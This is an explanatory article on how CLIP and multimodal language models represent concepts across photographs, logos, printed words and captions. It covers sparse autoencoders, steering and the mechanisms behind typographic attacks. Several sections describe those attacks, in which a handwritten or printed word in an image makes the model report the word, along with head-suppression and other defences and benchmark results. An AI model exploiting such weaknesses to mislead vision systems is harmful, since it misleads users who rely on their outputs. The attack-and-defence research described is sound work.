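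The results also changed between versions of the work. The first version, *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), reported that CLIP's scores lean towards text, whereas the 2026 version reports that they lean towards images. In a test that removes groups of dimensions from CLIP ViT-H/14, only 44 of the 1,024 dimensions belong to the cross-modal group. The examples are more informative than these totals. One image-dominant dimension responds to repeating patterns, which are hard to express in text, and one text-dominant dimension responds to emotional language, which is hard to express in an image.

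### Sparsity during CLIP's own training

*Sparse CLIP* builds sparse features into CLIP itself instead of training a separate autoencoder. It makes the final projection 72 times as wide, which gives a ViT-L/14 an embedding of 55,296 numbers, and adds a ReLU that sets negative numbers to zero. The model then trains with the usual contrastive loss on 2.2 billion image-caption pairs. Each number in the embedding serves as a feature, and about 280 to 470 are active per image, depending on the version and the dataset.

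The loss explains why the features are sparse and shared. When activations cannot be negative, their products cannot cancel, so an image and a wrong caption have a similarity near zero only if they activate almost entirely different features. An image and its own caption can be similar only if they activate some of the same features. A feature that activates only for images adds nothing to the similarity between an image and a caption. An ordinary autoencoder's loss rewards reconstruction, so it does not encourage features to be sparse and shared in this way.

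*Sparse CLIP* uses the modality score of Papadimitriou and colleagues and finds that most features respond to both images and text. The paper names each feature by running 98,619 words and phrases through the text encoder and choosing those that activate it most. The top images for the dog and cat features include photographs, logos and printed words, and these features also respond to the matching text strings. A "British" feature responds to a theme rather than one narrow concept, firing for pictures of currency, buildings and food, while its top words are mostly names of cities.

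The model performs about as well as an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data. Its average accuracy over six classification tests is 75.6 per cent, compared with 75.1 for the ordinary CLIP. It is slightly worse at finding the right image for a caption, with its first choice correct 43.7 per cent of the time instead of 45.5. The paper suggests this may be because the model's sparse embeddings concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things.

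Snapshots from 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 per cent of training show when the features form. At 1 per cent, most already respond to both images and text, although they fire about ten times as often as at the end. They do not usually begin as separate image and text features that merge later, but there are exceptions. The feature for Lionel Messi at first responded only to sports pictures and began responding to text later. The concept a feature responds to can also change completely during training. One feature went from goatees to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham, while another feature came to respond to Gosling.

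This model learned under different constraints, so its features do not describe those in OpenAI's CLIP. They show that a network can use one feature for a concept in photographs, logos, printed words and captions without losing much accuracy, but not that OpenAI's CLIP does so.

### Every image format but no captions

A feature can respond to dogs in every image format but not to the caption "a dog". Most of the autoencoders in the earlier sections work on the internal layers of the image encoder, so their features have no activation for captions.

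In the shared embedding space, a caption can activate the same features as an image, but text and image embeddings occupy separate regions, a separation called the modality gap. An image of a card with the word "dog" falls in the image region. The similarity scores given earlier for OpenAI's CLIP illustrate the size of the gap. Arbitrary ImageNet photographs are more similar to one another (0.485) than an image of a printed word is to the same word as a text string (0.317), though the two figures may come from different sizes of the model.

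In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.30, the dog photograph had a dot product of 0.34 and the caption had 0.26. If a dog logo had 0.33 and an image of the printed word had 0.32, the feature would fire for all three images but not for the caption. It would be a cross-format feature with a modality score of 1, the same score as a feature that responds only to photographs of dogs. Conversely, a feature that fires for dog photographs and dog captions, with a score near 0.5, may not fire for the printed word.

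The finding that most features belong to one modality is therefore not evidence against cross-format features in the image encoder. The photographs and captions from COCO could not reveal such features anyway, because they do not systematically show the same concept as a photograph, a logo and a printed word. To measure both modality and cross-format response, a researcher would have to add text strings to the grid of concepts and formats and record each feature's activation on every image and string.

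## When a written word overrides the object in the picture

A typographic attack is a word placed in an image that makes the model report the word instead of the object. Researchers at OpenAI discovered the effect in CLIP in early 2021, while studying neurons that respond to a concept in several formats. In the notes to their paper, Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford with noticing that CLIP used text to classify images and with proposing the attacks. The neurons could explain the effect, because if the printed word "iPod" activates the same neuron as a photograph of an iPod, the model may be unable to tell which is in the picture. A successful attack is consistent with cross-format features but doesn't prove that CLIP has them, since it could make the same error without them.

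### The apple and the poodle

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP recognized an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod, and a dog as a pizza because the word "pizza" was in the picture. When the researchers put dollar signs on a photograph of a poodle, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI attributed this to a "finance" neuron, number 1330, which responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The words "piggy bank" appear nowhere in the poodle picture, so CLIP had to connect the dollar signs with money, and money with the object.

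Later that month, Noever and Miller Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tested many variations of single images, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. CLIP classified an apple labelled "bee" as a bee with more than 98 per cent confidence. It also answered "bee" when the label was "beetle", which was not among the possible answers. They described CLIP's behaviour as "read first, look later", but in several of their examples the word did not override the picture. A small "bike" on a photograph of a Model T Ford only lowered the model's confidence, while a larger "mountain bike" changed the answer. On a crossword full of other words, CLIP answered "meat loaf" only when the label was in a dominant font size. On one photograph, black letters changed the answer but red ones did not. The advantage of the word over the object depends on how legible and prominent the word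 is.

Larger tests confirm that CLIP often, but not always, chooses the written word over the object. On RTA-100, a collection of 1,000 attack images in 100 categories, a ViT-H/14 version of CLIP chose the object in 53.4 per cent of cases and the written word in 42.0 per cent.

### From a shared feature to the error

The explanation by shared features has four premises:

1. One unit responds both to pictures of a concept and to its written name or symbol.
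2. Adding the word to a picture of something else activates that unit.
3. The unit's activation raises the score of the matching caption, whether an object or lettering caused it.
4. The increase is larger than the lead that the real object gives its own caption.

The finance neuron supports the first two premises. The third holds because later layers receive only the unit's activation, not its cause. Whether the fourth holds depends on the picture, as the examples with small or red letters show.

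But OpenAI's demonstration added dollar signs to the picture without directly controlling the finance neuron, unit 1330. Dollar signs also activate many other units, any of which could have raised the score for "piggy bank". A direct test would leave the dollar signs in place, hold the finance neuron at its usual level for a poodle, and check whether CLIP recognizes the dog again.

The error also doesn't require a feature shared by the word and the object. Suppose CLIP has one feature for photographed iPods and another for the printed word, and both directions have a dot product of 0.5 with the caption "an iPod". The printed word then raises that caption's score exactly as much as a shared feature with the same dot product would. CLIP compares images with captions, so the word only has to match the caption. This could even explain why CLIP labels a poodle covered in "$$$" a piggy bank, because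 the text encoder may itself place that string near "piggy bank".

### Separate parts for reading

The rival explanation is that some parts of the image encoder specialize in text and add the word's identity to the embedding, while other parts process the object. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* measured how well the image encoder matches printed words with photographs, and the results fit both explanations. The encoder picked the right printed name for 10.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 56.7 per cent when the names were text strings. For photographs of places, the figures were 15.6 and 37.3 per cent.

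CLIP's ability to read nonsense strings is harder to explain by shared features alone. CLIP picked the right string from 20,000 candidates for 61.8 per cent of pictures of random letter sequences, compared with 76.4 per cent for real words. A random letter sequence has no meaning that a photograph could show, so CLIP must also have a way to represent spelling.

Both explanations can be true if they describe different stages. Some attention heads may transfer information about lettering from the patches to the class token, while others transfer information about the animal. (An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention block, each with its own attention weights.) A feature in a later layer could then respond to the sum. Because the residual stream adds up contributions, the input to a feature with encoder direction $r$ also splits into one part per head. Leaving out the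 MLP blocks and normalization, its activation is

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h r\cdot o_h + b\Big),$$

where $o_h$ is what head $h$ adds to the class token and $b$ is the feature's offset. The table gives invented values for a dog feature with an offset of −1.

| Image | Input from animal heads | Input from lettering heads | Activation | Activation without lettering heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
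| photograph of a dog | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| card with the word "dog" | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| photograph of a cat labelled "dog" | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The feature responds to both dogs and the word "dog", although no single attention head does, and it contributes to the error on the labelled cat. If researchers switched off the heads that respond to lettering, the feature would still respond to dogs but not to the word.

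### Where the word enters the class token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads. They printed a wrong class name on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and trained two linear classifiers on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the printed word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually across the layers. Accuracy for the word was low in the first half of the network, then rose steeply and exceeded 99 per cent at the last layer. The gains came from the attention blocks, while the MLP blocks tended to lower accuracy.

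To find the attention heads responsible, researchers printed text on 10,000 photographs, in the bottom two rows of patches. For each head, they measured what share of the class token's attention to patches went to those rows. In a ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. Accuracy on the printed word rose only after the layers containing these heads.

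The highest-scoring head behaves somewhat like a switch. When an image contains little text, the class token directs much of its attention in this head to itself, so the head transfers little from the patches. Hufe and colleagues found that the attacks became weaker when they forced the selected heads to attend more to the class token and stronger when they forced more attention to the patches, which is causal evidence that these heads transmit the word.

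Their defence removes heads' contributions to the class token one head at a time, in order of score, and keeps each removal that improves accuracy under attack. It stops when accuracy on normal pictures has fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement. It removed at most 10.1 per cent of a model's heads and raised accuracy on attack images by up to 31 points.

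### Looking inside the heads

A head can attend to letters without passing on what they spell. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues therefore used sparse dictionaries to examine what the heads output. An ordinary sparse autoencoder works on the combined output of all heads, but theirs has a separate encoder for each head, so every feature belongs to exactly one head. A joint decoder then predicts what the whole attention block adds to the residual stream. They trained these dictionaries on ImageNet photographs for the last fifth of the layers in five CLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14.

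They then calculated how much each feature's activation depends on lettering. Let $a_j$ be the class token's attention to token $j$, and let $g_j$ be the dot product of the feature's encoder direction with the vector that the head takes from that token. The head's input to the feature is $b = \sum_j a_j g_j$. If the score $s_j$ that determines the attention to token $j$ increases slightly, this input changes at the rate

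$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - b).$$

The rate is positive when the token supports the feature more than the attention-weighted average does. The Text Attribution Score is the average of these rates over the patches with text, with negative values set to zero. Its normalized version divides the score for the text patches by the sum of that score and the score for all other patches, so it runs from 0 to 1. The researchers shrink each picture slightly and print a word in the margin so that they know where the text is.

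Here is an invented case with four patches:

| Patch | Attention | Match with the feature | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| letters, first patch | 0.4 | 3 | 0.48 |
| letters, second patch | 0.2 | 1 | −0.16 |
| object, first patch | 0.2 | 0 | −0.36 |
| object, second patch | 0.2 | 2 | 0.04 |

The input $b$ is 1.8. The text patches score $0.48/2 = 0.24$ and the others $0.04/2 = 0.02$, so the normalized score is $0.24/0.26 = 0.92$. The attention share used in *Dyslexify* would be 0.6. If the feature matched only the object patches, the normalized score would be 0, but the attention share would still be 0.6.

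Liu and colleagues averaged the scores of each head's features and labeled a head "lexical" if its average was unusually high for its layer. Heads at the other end of the scale are "semantic" and have features for things such as mallards and film cameras. The researchers left the many heads in between unclassified. They also tried choosing heads by the Clarity Score, reasoning that pictures that share only text look different from one another. The two scores mostly agreed in the late layers.

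The features in lexical heads fire for product labels, book covers, watermarks and engraved plaques. One of them responds to "Tamron" and "Tabor", which have similar spelling but unrelated meanings. Replacing the printed words with scrambled letter shapes left the ranking of heads by text attribution almost unchanged in ViT-B/16, with a correlation of 0.98, and fairly similar in ViT-H/14, with 0.79. The heads therefore respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms a word. Some heads in ViT-B/16 may respond to the border itself, since plain borders without writing also gave a moderately accurate ranking.

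But a head that responds to writing in general can still transmit which word it is, because its individual features may distinguish words. When the researchers used 100 different words, 69 per cent of the text features in the last layer of ViT-B/16 had the same word on at least five of the ten images that activated them most strongly. The scrambled letters don't show whether these features also represent what the words mean.

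### Suppressing the lexical heads

Liu and colleagues suppress a lexical head by making the class token attend only to itself in that head, which blocks all information from the patches. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* introduced a collection of photographs of everyday objects with misleading sticky notes. Suppressing heads chosen by text attribution raised average accuracy on this collection from 45.6 to 75.8 per cent over the five models. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures fell only from 81.5 to 81.1 per cent.

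On average, removing random heads doesn't have this effect. For each model, the researchers drew 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the set chosen by Clarity Score. On pictures with synthetic text, removing the random sets produced an average change of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model, while removing the chosen heads produced gains of 12.8 to 23.3 points. In ViT-bigG/14, though, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the chosen one.

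That model also had the largest drop in accuracy on ordinary pictures. With heads chosen by Clarity Score, accuracy fell by 2.9 points on half of the test set and by 3.3 points on all of it. With heads chosen by text attribution, it fell by only 0.7 points on the full set. Some of the heads chosen by Clarity Score were evidently useful for recognizing objects.

An adaptive version reduces this loss by suppressing a head only when its output is unusually strong. For each selected head, the researchers measure the length of the vector it adds to the class token on pictures without text, and record the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. On a new picture, they suppress the head only if the length $\varphi$ satisfies

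$$\frac{\varphi - \mu}{\sigma} > \theta.$$

For example, with a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold $\theta$ of 1, the head stays active up to a length of 2.5. This rule cut the loss in ViT-bigG/14 to 0.4 points but let some attacks through again. On the sticky-note photographs, average accuracy with the Clarity Score fell from 82.4 to 76.8 per cent.

These results are strong evidence that a small set of late heads carries much of the word's influence. They are weaker evidence about the dictionaries, because a conventional dictionary for all heads together and a calculation without any dictionary both ranked the heads about as well by text attribution. The defence can therefore work even if the dictionary's features describe poorly what CLIP represents.

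The separation into lexical and semantic features is also not evidence against cross-format features, because a dictionary in which every feature belongs to one head cannot contain a feature that combines two heads. Liu and colleagues note that a feature drawing on all heads could fire both for an object's shape and for its written name. They treat this as contamination because it lowers the Clarity Score, but the dog feature in the earlier example works this way. In their conventional dictionary, the most important head for a feature typically supplied only 10 to 14 per cent of the feature's encoder weight, so most features combine many heads. They did not check whether any of these features combine a picture of an object with its written name.

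### Other defences

Researchers have tried to stop written words from overriding objects by intervening at almost every stage between the pixels and the final comparison with captions. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* intervenes at the end, applying a learned projection called "forget to spell" to the embedding. The projection is trained to make an image with added text similar to the same image without it, and dissimilar to a picture of the text alone. It raised accuracy from 49.4 to 77.2 per cent on 180 photographs containing misleading text.

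Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix inserts a learned token before the class name in the captions and leaves the image encoder unchanged. That this works shows that the embedding of an attacked picture still contains a good deal of information about the object, even when the written word outweighs the object in the comparison with the captions.

Joseph and colleagues suppressed sparse autoencoder features in the last layer of a ViT-B/32. They selected features whose average activation was at least 1 higher when ImageNet-100 pictures had a word on them, then added features that point in similar directions. Setting these 495 features, out of 49,152, to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

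| Defence for ViT-B/32 | RTA-100 | PAINT | Sticky notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| feature suppression | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

PAINT is another small collection of objects with misleading notes. On the sticky-note photographs, combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, so each must correct some errors that the other misses.

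The first step Joseph and colleagues used to choose features finds those for writing in general, and would miss a feature for a single word, even one that responds across formats. If the attack words are spread evenly over 100 class names, "dog" appears on only one picture in 100. A cross-format dog feature whose activation rises by 5 on those pictures then has an average increase of 0.05, far below the cut-off of 1. Such a feature could be selected only in the second step, through its direction. The improvement suggests that much of the word's influence can be removed without altering most cross-format features, but the paper doesn't report what each step contributes.

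In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues replace the trained dictionary with random directions in each head's output space, 16 for every dimension, and calculate the normalized Text Attribution Score for each direction. The search uses 1,280 images and takes less than a minute per model. The method raised CLIP's accuracy on objects and made it choose the written word less often. In ViT-H/14, the share of RTA-100 images for which the model chose the written word fell from 42.0 to 14.4 per cent.

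The next table compares the methods on the same five models, giving average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | RTA-100 | Sticky notes | PAINT | ImageNet-100 without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 81.4 |
| *Dyslexify* | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 81.3 |
| random directions (July) | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| head dictionaries, text attribution | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 81.1 |
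| the same, adaptive | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 81.2 |
| head dictionaries, Clarity Score | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 80.5 |
| the same, adaptive | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 81.4 |

Differences of a few points between these methods mean little, because the sticky-note collection has fewer than 200 photographs and exists in different versions. The percentages for the head dictionaries are consistent with a test of 160 photographs, while those for Defense-Prefix and the July method are consistent with one of 180. In the July paper, the undefended models averaged 51.3 per cent on the sticky notes, not 45.6. The average for *Dyslexify* on the same collection is 70.7 per cent in the original paper, 67.6 in the July paper and 63.7 in the November one. Comparing each method with the undefended model is more reliable, and those gains are all large.

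Random directions work about as well as trained features, which further suggests that the important finding concerns the heads. The defences show where writing enters the class token, but not how CLIP represents the concept afterwards.

### The missing experiment

Under both explanations, suppressing lexical heads should protect CLIP, whether the heads feed a shared dog feature or a separate feature for the printed word. Either way, the word no longer activates the feature and CLIP recognizes the cat again, so accuracy under attack can't distinguish the two explanations.

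The informative measurement is the activation of a cross-format feature with and without the lexical heads. Liu and colleagues don't report it, and neither do Hufe and colleagues. A researcher would first use the grid of concepts and formats to find features that respond to a concept as a photograph, a drawing and a printed word. The next step would be to suppress the lexical heads and show the same images again. There are three main possibilities:

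- **The feature stops responding to the word but still responds to photographs and drawings.** The lexical heads then supply the word to a feature that other heads activate for pictures.
- **The feature still responds to the word.** The word then reaches it by another route, such as heads that the method did not select.
- **The feature responds less to everything.** The selected heads then also carry information about objects, or the intervention disturbs the network more generally.

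The feature has to come from an autoencoder on the class token, at a layer after the last suppressed head. Suppression in these CLIP experiments changes only what the class token receives, so it would hardly affect a feature on the patches that show the letters. Suppressing an equal number of random heads would be a control.

Even the first outcome wouldn't prove that the shared feature causes the error, because the same heads may activate other features that matter more. To test this, a researcher could leave the heads active and show CLIP a cat labelled "dog", while holding the dog feature at the value it has for the same cat without the label. If CLIP then classified the image as a cat, the shared feature would be necessary for the error. Other features would be sufficient if CLIP still classified it as a dog.

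### What is lost without reading

Accuracy on ImageNet-100 is a poor measure of how much these defences impair CLIP's reading, since few of its pictures require reading. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* measured the loss directly. After the "forget to spell" projection, CLIP matched pictures of real words with the right string 1.4 per cent of the time, down from 76.3 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures also fell, from 56.7 to 50.4 per cent. This second drop could mean that words and objects share some directions in the embedding, but the projection also halves the number of dimensions, which may be enough to explain it.

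Liu and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing lexical heads sacrifices legitimate reading, and they leave measuring this loss to future work. The loss probably matters most where objects look alike and only the label distinguishes them, as with two brands of medicine in similar boxes. It would also affect searches for book covers, posters or street signs. In Maini and colleagues' sample, about a fifth of web captions fit only the text in the picture, and a model that ignores text would have little basis for matching those captions to their images.

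The adaptive version doesn't solve this problem. It suppresses a head when the head's output is unusually strong, which happens when a picture contains writing. The heads respond to scrambled letters much as they do to words, so the strength of their output probably doesn't indicate whether a label is correct. The method may therefore stop CLIP from reading the labels in a photograph of a pharmacy shelf, where reading would help most. Its small loss on ordinary pictures shows mainly that it seldom intervenes when there is nothing to read.

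In some applications, reading text has little value. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP model for skin lesions, where a written label can make the model classify a melanoma as a harmless mole. Such labels lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and suppressing the heads that transmit text restored up to 19.3 points. Suppression also raised accuracy on pictures without added labels in three of four collections, so these heads seem to do more harm than good in a model that only has to judge skin.

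## What shared features mean for multimodal language models

A multimodal language model receives images through a vision encoder such as CLIP. A classifier for skin lesions loses little by ignoring text, but a multimodal model needs to handle both text and objects. It should name the dog in a photograph, read the word "dog" on a garden gate, and use the question to work out which of the two matters. Cross-format features may help with this, depending on which of CLIP's activations reach the language model and how it uses them.

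### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA is an open model that connects CLIP to the language model Vicuna. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version that *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* examines, an image goes through four steps:

1. CLIP's ViT-L/14 cuts an image of 336 × 336 pixels into 24 × 24 = 576 patches and processes them together with the class token.
2. LLaVA takes the patch tokens from CLIP's penultimate layer.
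3. A small network called the projector maps each patch token into the space of the language model's word embeddings. The results are visual tokens.
4. The language model receives the visual tokens along with the tokens of the question, and generates its answer piece by piece.

CLIP's training explains why the penultimate layer is a sensible choice. The contrastive loss depends only on the final state of the class token, so the last layer's patch outputs don't affect it. The patch tokens that enter the last layer do affect the loss, because the class token collects information from them there.

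Many of the autoencoders in the earlier sections decompose the class token, which a model like LLaVA may never receive. A dog feature on the class token is therefore only indirect evidence about the language model's input. The patch tokens could represent the same concept in a different direction, or only on the patches that show the animal. For the same reason, defences that stop CLIP's class token from picking up information from written text would leave LLaVA's visual tokens almost unchanged.

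An autoencoder on the patch tokens does describe what the language model receives. It writes patch token $v_i$ as a sum of feature directions $d_j$ with activations $a_{ij}$, plus an offset $b$ and an error $e_i$. If the projector is a linear map $W$, the visual token is

$$W v_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,W d_j + W b + W e_i .$$

Each CLIP feature thus adds a fixed direction, $W d_j$, to the language model's input. Suppose a patch of fur activates a dog feature at 4 and a fur feature at 3, while a patch of lettering activates the dog feature at 3 and a letter feature at 5. Both visual tokens contain the dog direction, but one also contains the fur direction and the other the letter direction. In CLIP's own classifications, the dog feature counts towards "a dog" whatever activated it, but a language model can learn to use the fur and letter directions to treat the two patches differently.

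### Turning one feature up or down

Pach and colleagues inserted an autoencoder with 65,536 features between CLIP and LLaVA's projector. They trained it on two randomly chosen tokens from each ImageNet photograph. To steer LLaVA, they set one feature to a fixed value on all the tokens and sent the decoder's output to the projector. They did not change the question or the language model.

In one demonstration, researchers gave LLaVA a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased the activation of a pencil feature, the poem first mentioned qualities of a pencil and eventually was only about a pencil. In another demonstration, they set the features for knives and laptops to negative values. LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and the laptop as a computer monitor, then left them out, but still described the strawberries and the pencil holder nearby. No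 image gives a feature a negative activation, so this intervention goes further than removing the concept.

A larger test covered 100 features. To test insertion, the researchers raised a feature's activation and gave LLaVA ten unrelated requests, such as inventing a new holiday. To test suppression, they lowered the activation and asked for image descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers. The comparison method, difference in means, steers along the difference between the average activations with and without a concept.

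| Outcome | Single feature | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| inserted concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| answer still follows the request | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| suppressed concept is gone | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| unrelated content remains | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The single features were no better at adding or removing a concept, but they disturbed the rest of the answer less. Insertion failed about half the time, and more than a third of the suppressed concepts still appeared. Pach and colleagues also point out that some features that detect a concept have no clear effect when raised.

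They then set one feature to 100 and asked LLaVA to name the content of an image in exactly one word. With a white image, the similarity between that word and the feature's 16 top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Photographs paired with their correct class names average 0.283, so steering closed about two thirds of the gap. The similarities were computed with CLIP itself, so the check is somewhat circular.

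These experiments show that a single direction in CLIP can change what a language model writes. Because the researchers identified the features from photographs and then applied them by hand, the experiments don't show that the same direction responds to a concept in several formats. A more direct test would be to ablate a dog feature and ask LLaVA about a pet-food logo, a gate with the word "dog" on it and a photograph of a dog.

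### A language model on sparse CLIP embeddings

The encoder in *Sparse CLIP* produces an embedding that already consists of sparse features, so it needs no separate autoencoder. Most of these features respond to both images and captions. Its developers connected the encoder to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct through a two-layer adapter. They first trained the adapter alone, then trained it together with the language model on 2.5 million images with questions and answers. They did the same with an ordinary CLIP and with an even sparser version of their encoder.

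| Encoder | MMMU (expert subjects) | AI2D (diagrams) | TextVQA (text in images) | POPE (invented objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary CLIP | 39.6 | 67.2 | 48.9 | 80.8 |
| sparse | 40.8 | 66.4 | 51.3 | 82.0 |
| sparser | 41.7 | 70.6 | 48.5 | 80.7 |

TextVQA is the most relevant benchmark here because its questions require reading. One sparse version of CLIP scores 2.4 points above the ordinary CLIP and the other 0.4 points below, so sharing features between images and captions doesn't seem to impair the language model's reading. Whether sparsity improves reading is less clear, because the wider projection also adds 14 per cent to the vision encoder's parameters. The developers leave open whether the gains come from the extra parameters or the sparsity. They also don't specify whether the adapter receives patch tokens or one embedding for the whole image.

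Shared features make steering more convenient because a researcher can find the features for cats by running the word "cat" through the text encoder, instead of searching for pictures that activate them. With the sparser model, the developers set the features for "dog" to zero and those for "cat" to 2.0, and the answer to "What's in the picture?" changed from a dog to a cat. In another example, they suppressed "password" to keep a sensitive concept out of the answer.

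Researchers tested the method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by suppressing the correct class and boosting a random one. Answers shifted from the correct class towards the random one, and shifted more when the researchers changed more features or used higher strengths. But at high strengths, changing several features often corrupted the output. A strength of 2.0 on one or two features worked best. The researchers counted an output as corrupted if it was abnormally long, so this measure would miss answers that were short and wrong.

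The password example raises a problem that class names don't, because the features for the concept "password" may not be the ones that carry a password's characters. A model with those features suppressed could stop mentioning passwords and still copy out the string from a note on a monitor. To be useful for security, suppression would have to pass a test with questions that ask for the text directly.

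### Where visual tokens come to match language features

A language model may represent visual tokens and word embeddings differently, even though they have the same number of dimensions. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They connected CLIP ViT-L/14 to the language model Gemma-2-2b through a single linear map and trained only that map. The language model received 256 patch tokens and no class token.

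Because the language model never changed, the researchers could run sparse autoencoders trained on its text activations on the visual tokens at every layer. They measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed the tokens and how many features they used. After removing very common features, they also took the three strongest for each of 1,000 images and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the image.

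All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. In the earlier layers, the language features described the visual tokens poorly. Most of the match therefore develops in the language model's own layers, and the linear map doesn't translate a CLIP feature for dogs directly into the language model's representation of the word "dog". The third measure is lenient because it needs only one matching description out of three. If each description matched by chance 10 per cent of the time, 27 per cent of images would pass. But chance alone wouldn't explain why the rate rises steeply with depth.

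Chen, Gallifant and colleagues saw a similar trend in a LLaVA model built on Gemma-2B, again with autoencoders trained on text. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and looked for features that many images of a class share. The table gives the most widely shared feature for 100 images of dolphins.

| Layer | Description of the feature | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | technical information on cooking recipes and server deployment | 30 |
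| 6 | phrases related to a book, *The Blue Zones* | 25 |
| 10 | underwater animals and marine research | 88 |
| 12 | oceanic animals and their habitats | 77 |

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma 3 4B, a model trained on images and text. They replaced each MLP block in its language model with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate the block's output. Features that combine appearance with meaning appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. Even in late layers, some features grouped sea otters, seals and beavers by appearance. When the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the model completed "This is the planet" with Earth instead of Mars. They made such interventions on the version with transcoders, which only approximates the original model.

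The evidence from LLaVA 1.5 is harder to interpret. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, asked the model in text to define something, such as a clock, and separately asked it to describe a picture of one. They found many of the same middle-layer features active in both cases, but for the picture they took the activations from LLaVA's written response. A definition and a description of a clock use similar words, so the overlap could come from the text the model was writing rather than from the visual tokens.

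None of these studies compared a photograph with a printed word, so they don't show how a multimodal model comes to answer "dog" to both a photograph of a dog and an image of the word. CLIP may already represent the two images with a common feature, or it may use separate features and the language model may form a shared representation in its middle layers.

### Drawings that consist of text

Language models can form such links without an image encoder. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, October 2025) describes features in Anthropic's Claude models that respond to one concept in several kinds of text. One feature responds to the eyes of faces in ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters), the eyes of faces in SVG (code that defines a drawing as a list of shapes), and sentences about eyes in several languages. The researchers removed all comments from the code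 so that no label could identify the shapes. They found similar features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats, using autoencoders on a middle layer.

These features depend heavily on context. An "@" activates the eye feature only after enough lines of a face have appeared, and an SVG circle does so only after a larger shape that could be a head. When the researchers moved the code for an eye to the top of a drawing of a dog, the response to that eye fell, even though the finished drawing contained the same shapes. The language model processes the code from beginning to end, so it reached the eye before the head. CLIP's image encoder, by contrast, processes all the patches of a picture together.

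The features can also respond to the wrong thing, with errors similar to those of cross-format features. In one arrangement of the code, the feature for mouths and lips responded most strongly to the dog's red collar, a rounded shape near the eyes that might well be a mouth in another drawing.

Steering also worked in this setting. When the researchers asked a Claude model for a drawing in the style of a smiley face and lowered a feature that normally precedes the word "smile", the new face frowned. At intermediate strengths, its mouth was straight. Raising a corresponding cat feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. Steering was more effective with features that promote a word in the output than with features that only respond to a concept in the input. This difference may also explain some of the failures in LLaVA.

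All of these inputs are text strings, so the features don't cross image formats as CLIP's do. The training also differs, since a language model learns by predicting text and CLIP learns by matching images with captions. Tarng and colleagues present the work as preliminary and give examples but no hit rates or false-alarm rates. Still, their work makes the second possibility above more plausible, because a language model that links a drawing in code with a sentence about eyes could also link two visual tokens that CLIP represents differently.

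### Misleading words in photographs

Typographic attacks provide the most direct evidence of how multimodal models handle words and objects. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. For comparison, they made versions with the writing covered in the colour of the note. They asked each model what the picture showed and offered two answers, the object and the written word.

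| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8B | 98% | 40% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 98% | 58% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 99% | 58% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99% | 85% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97% | 58% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99% | 52% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 99% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% |

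With two options, a score below 50 per cent means the model chose the written word more often than the object. Warning the model in the prompt about typographic attacks made hardly any difference.

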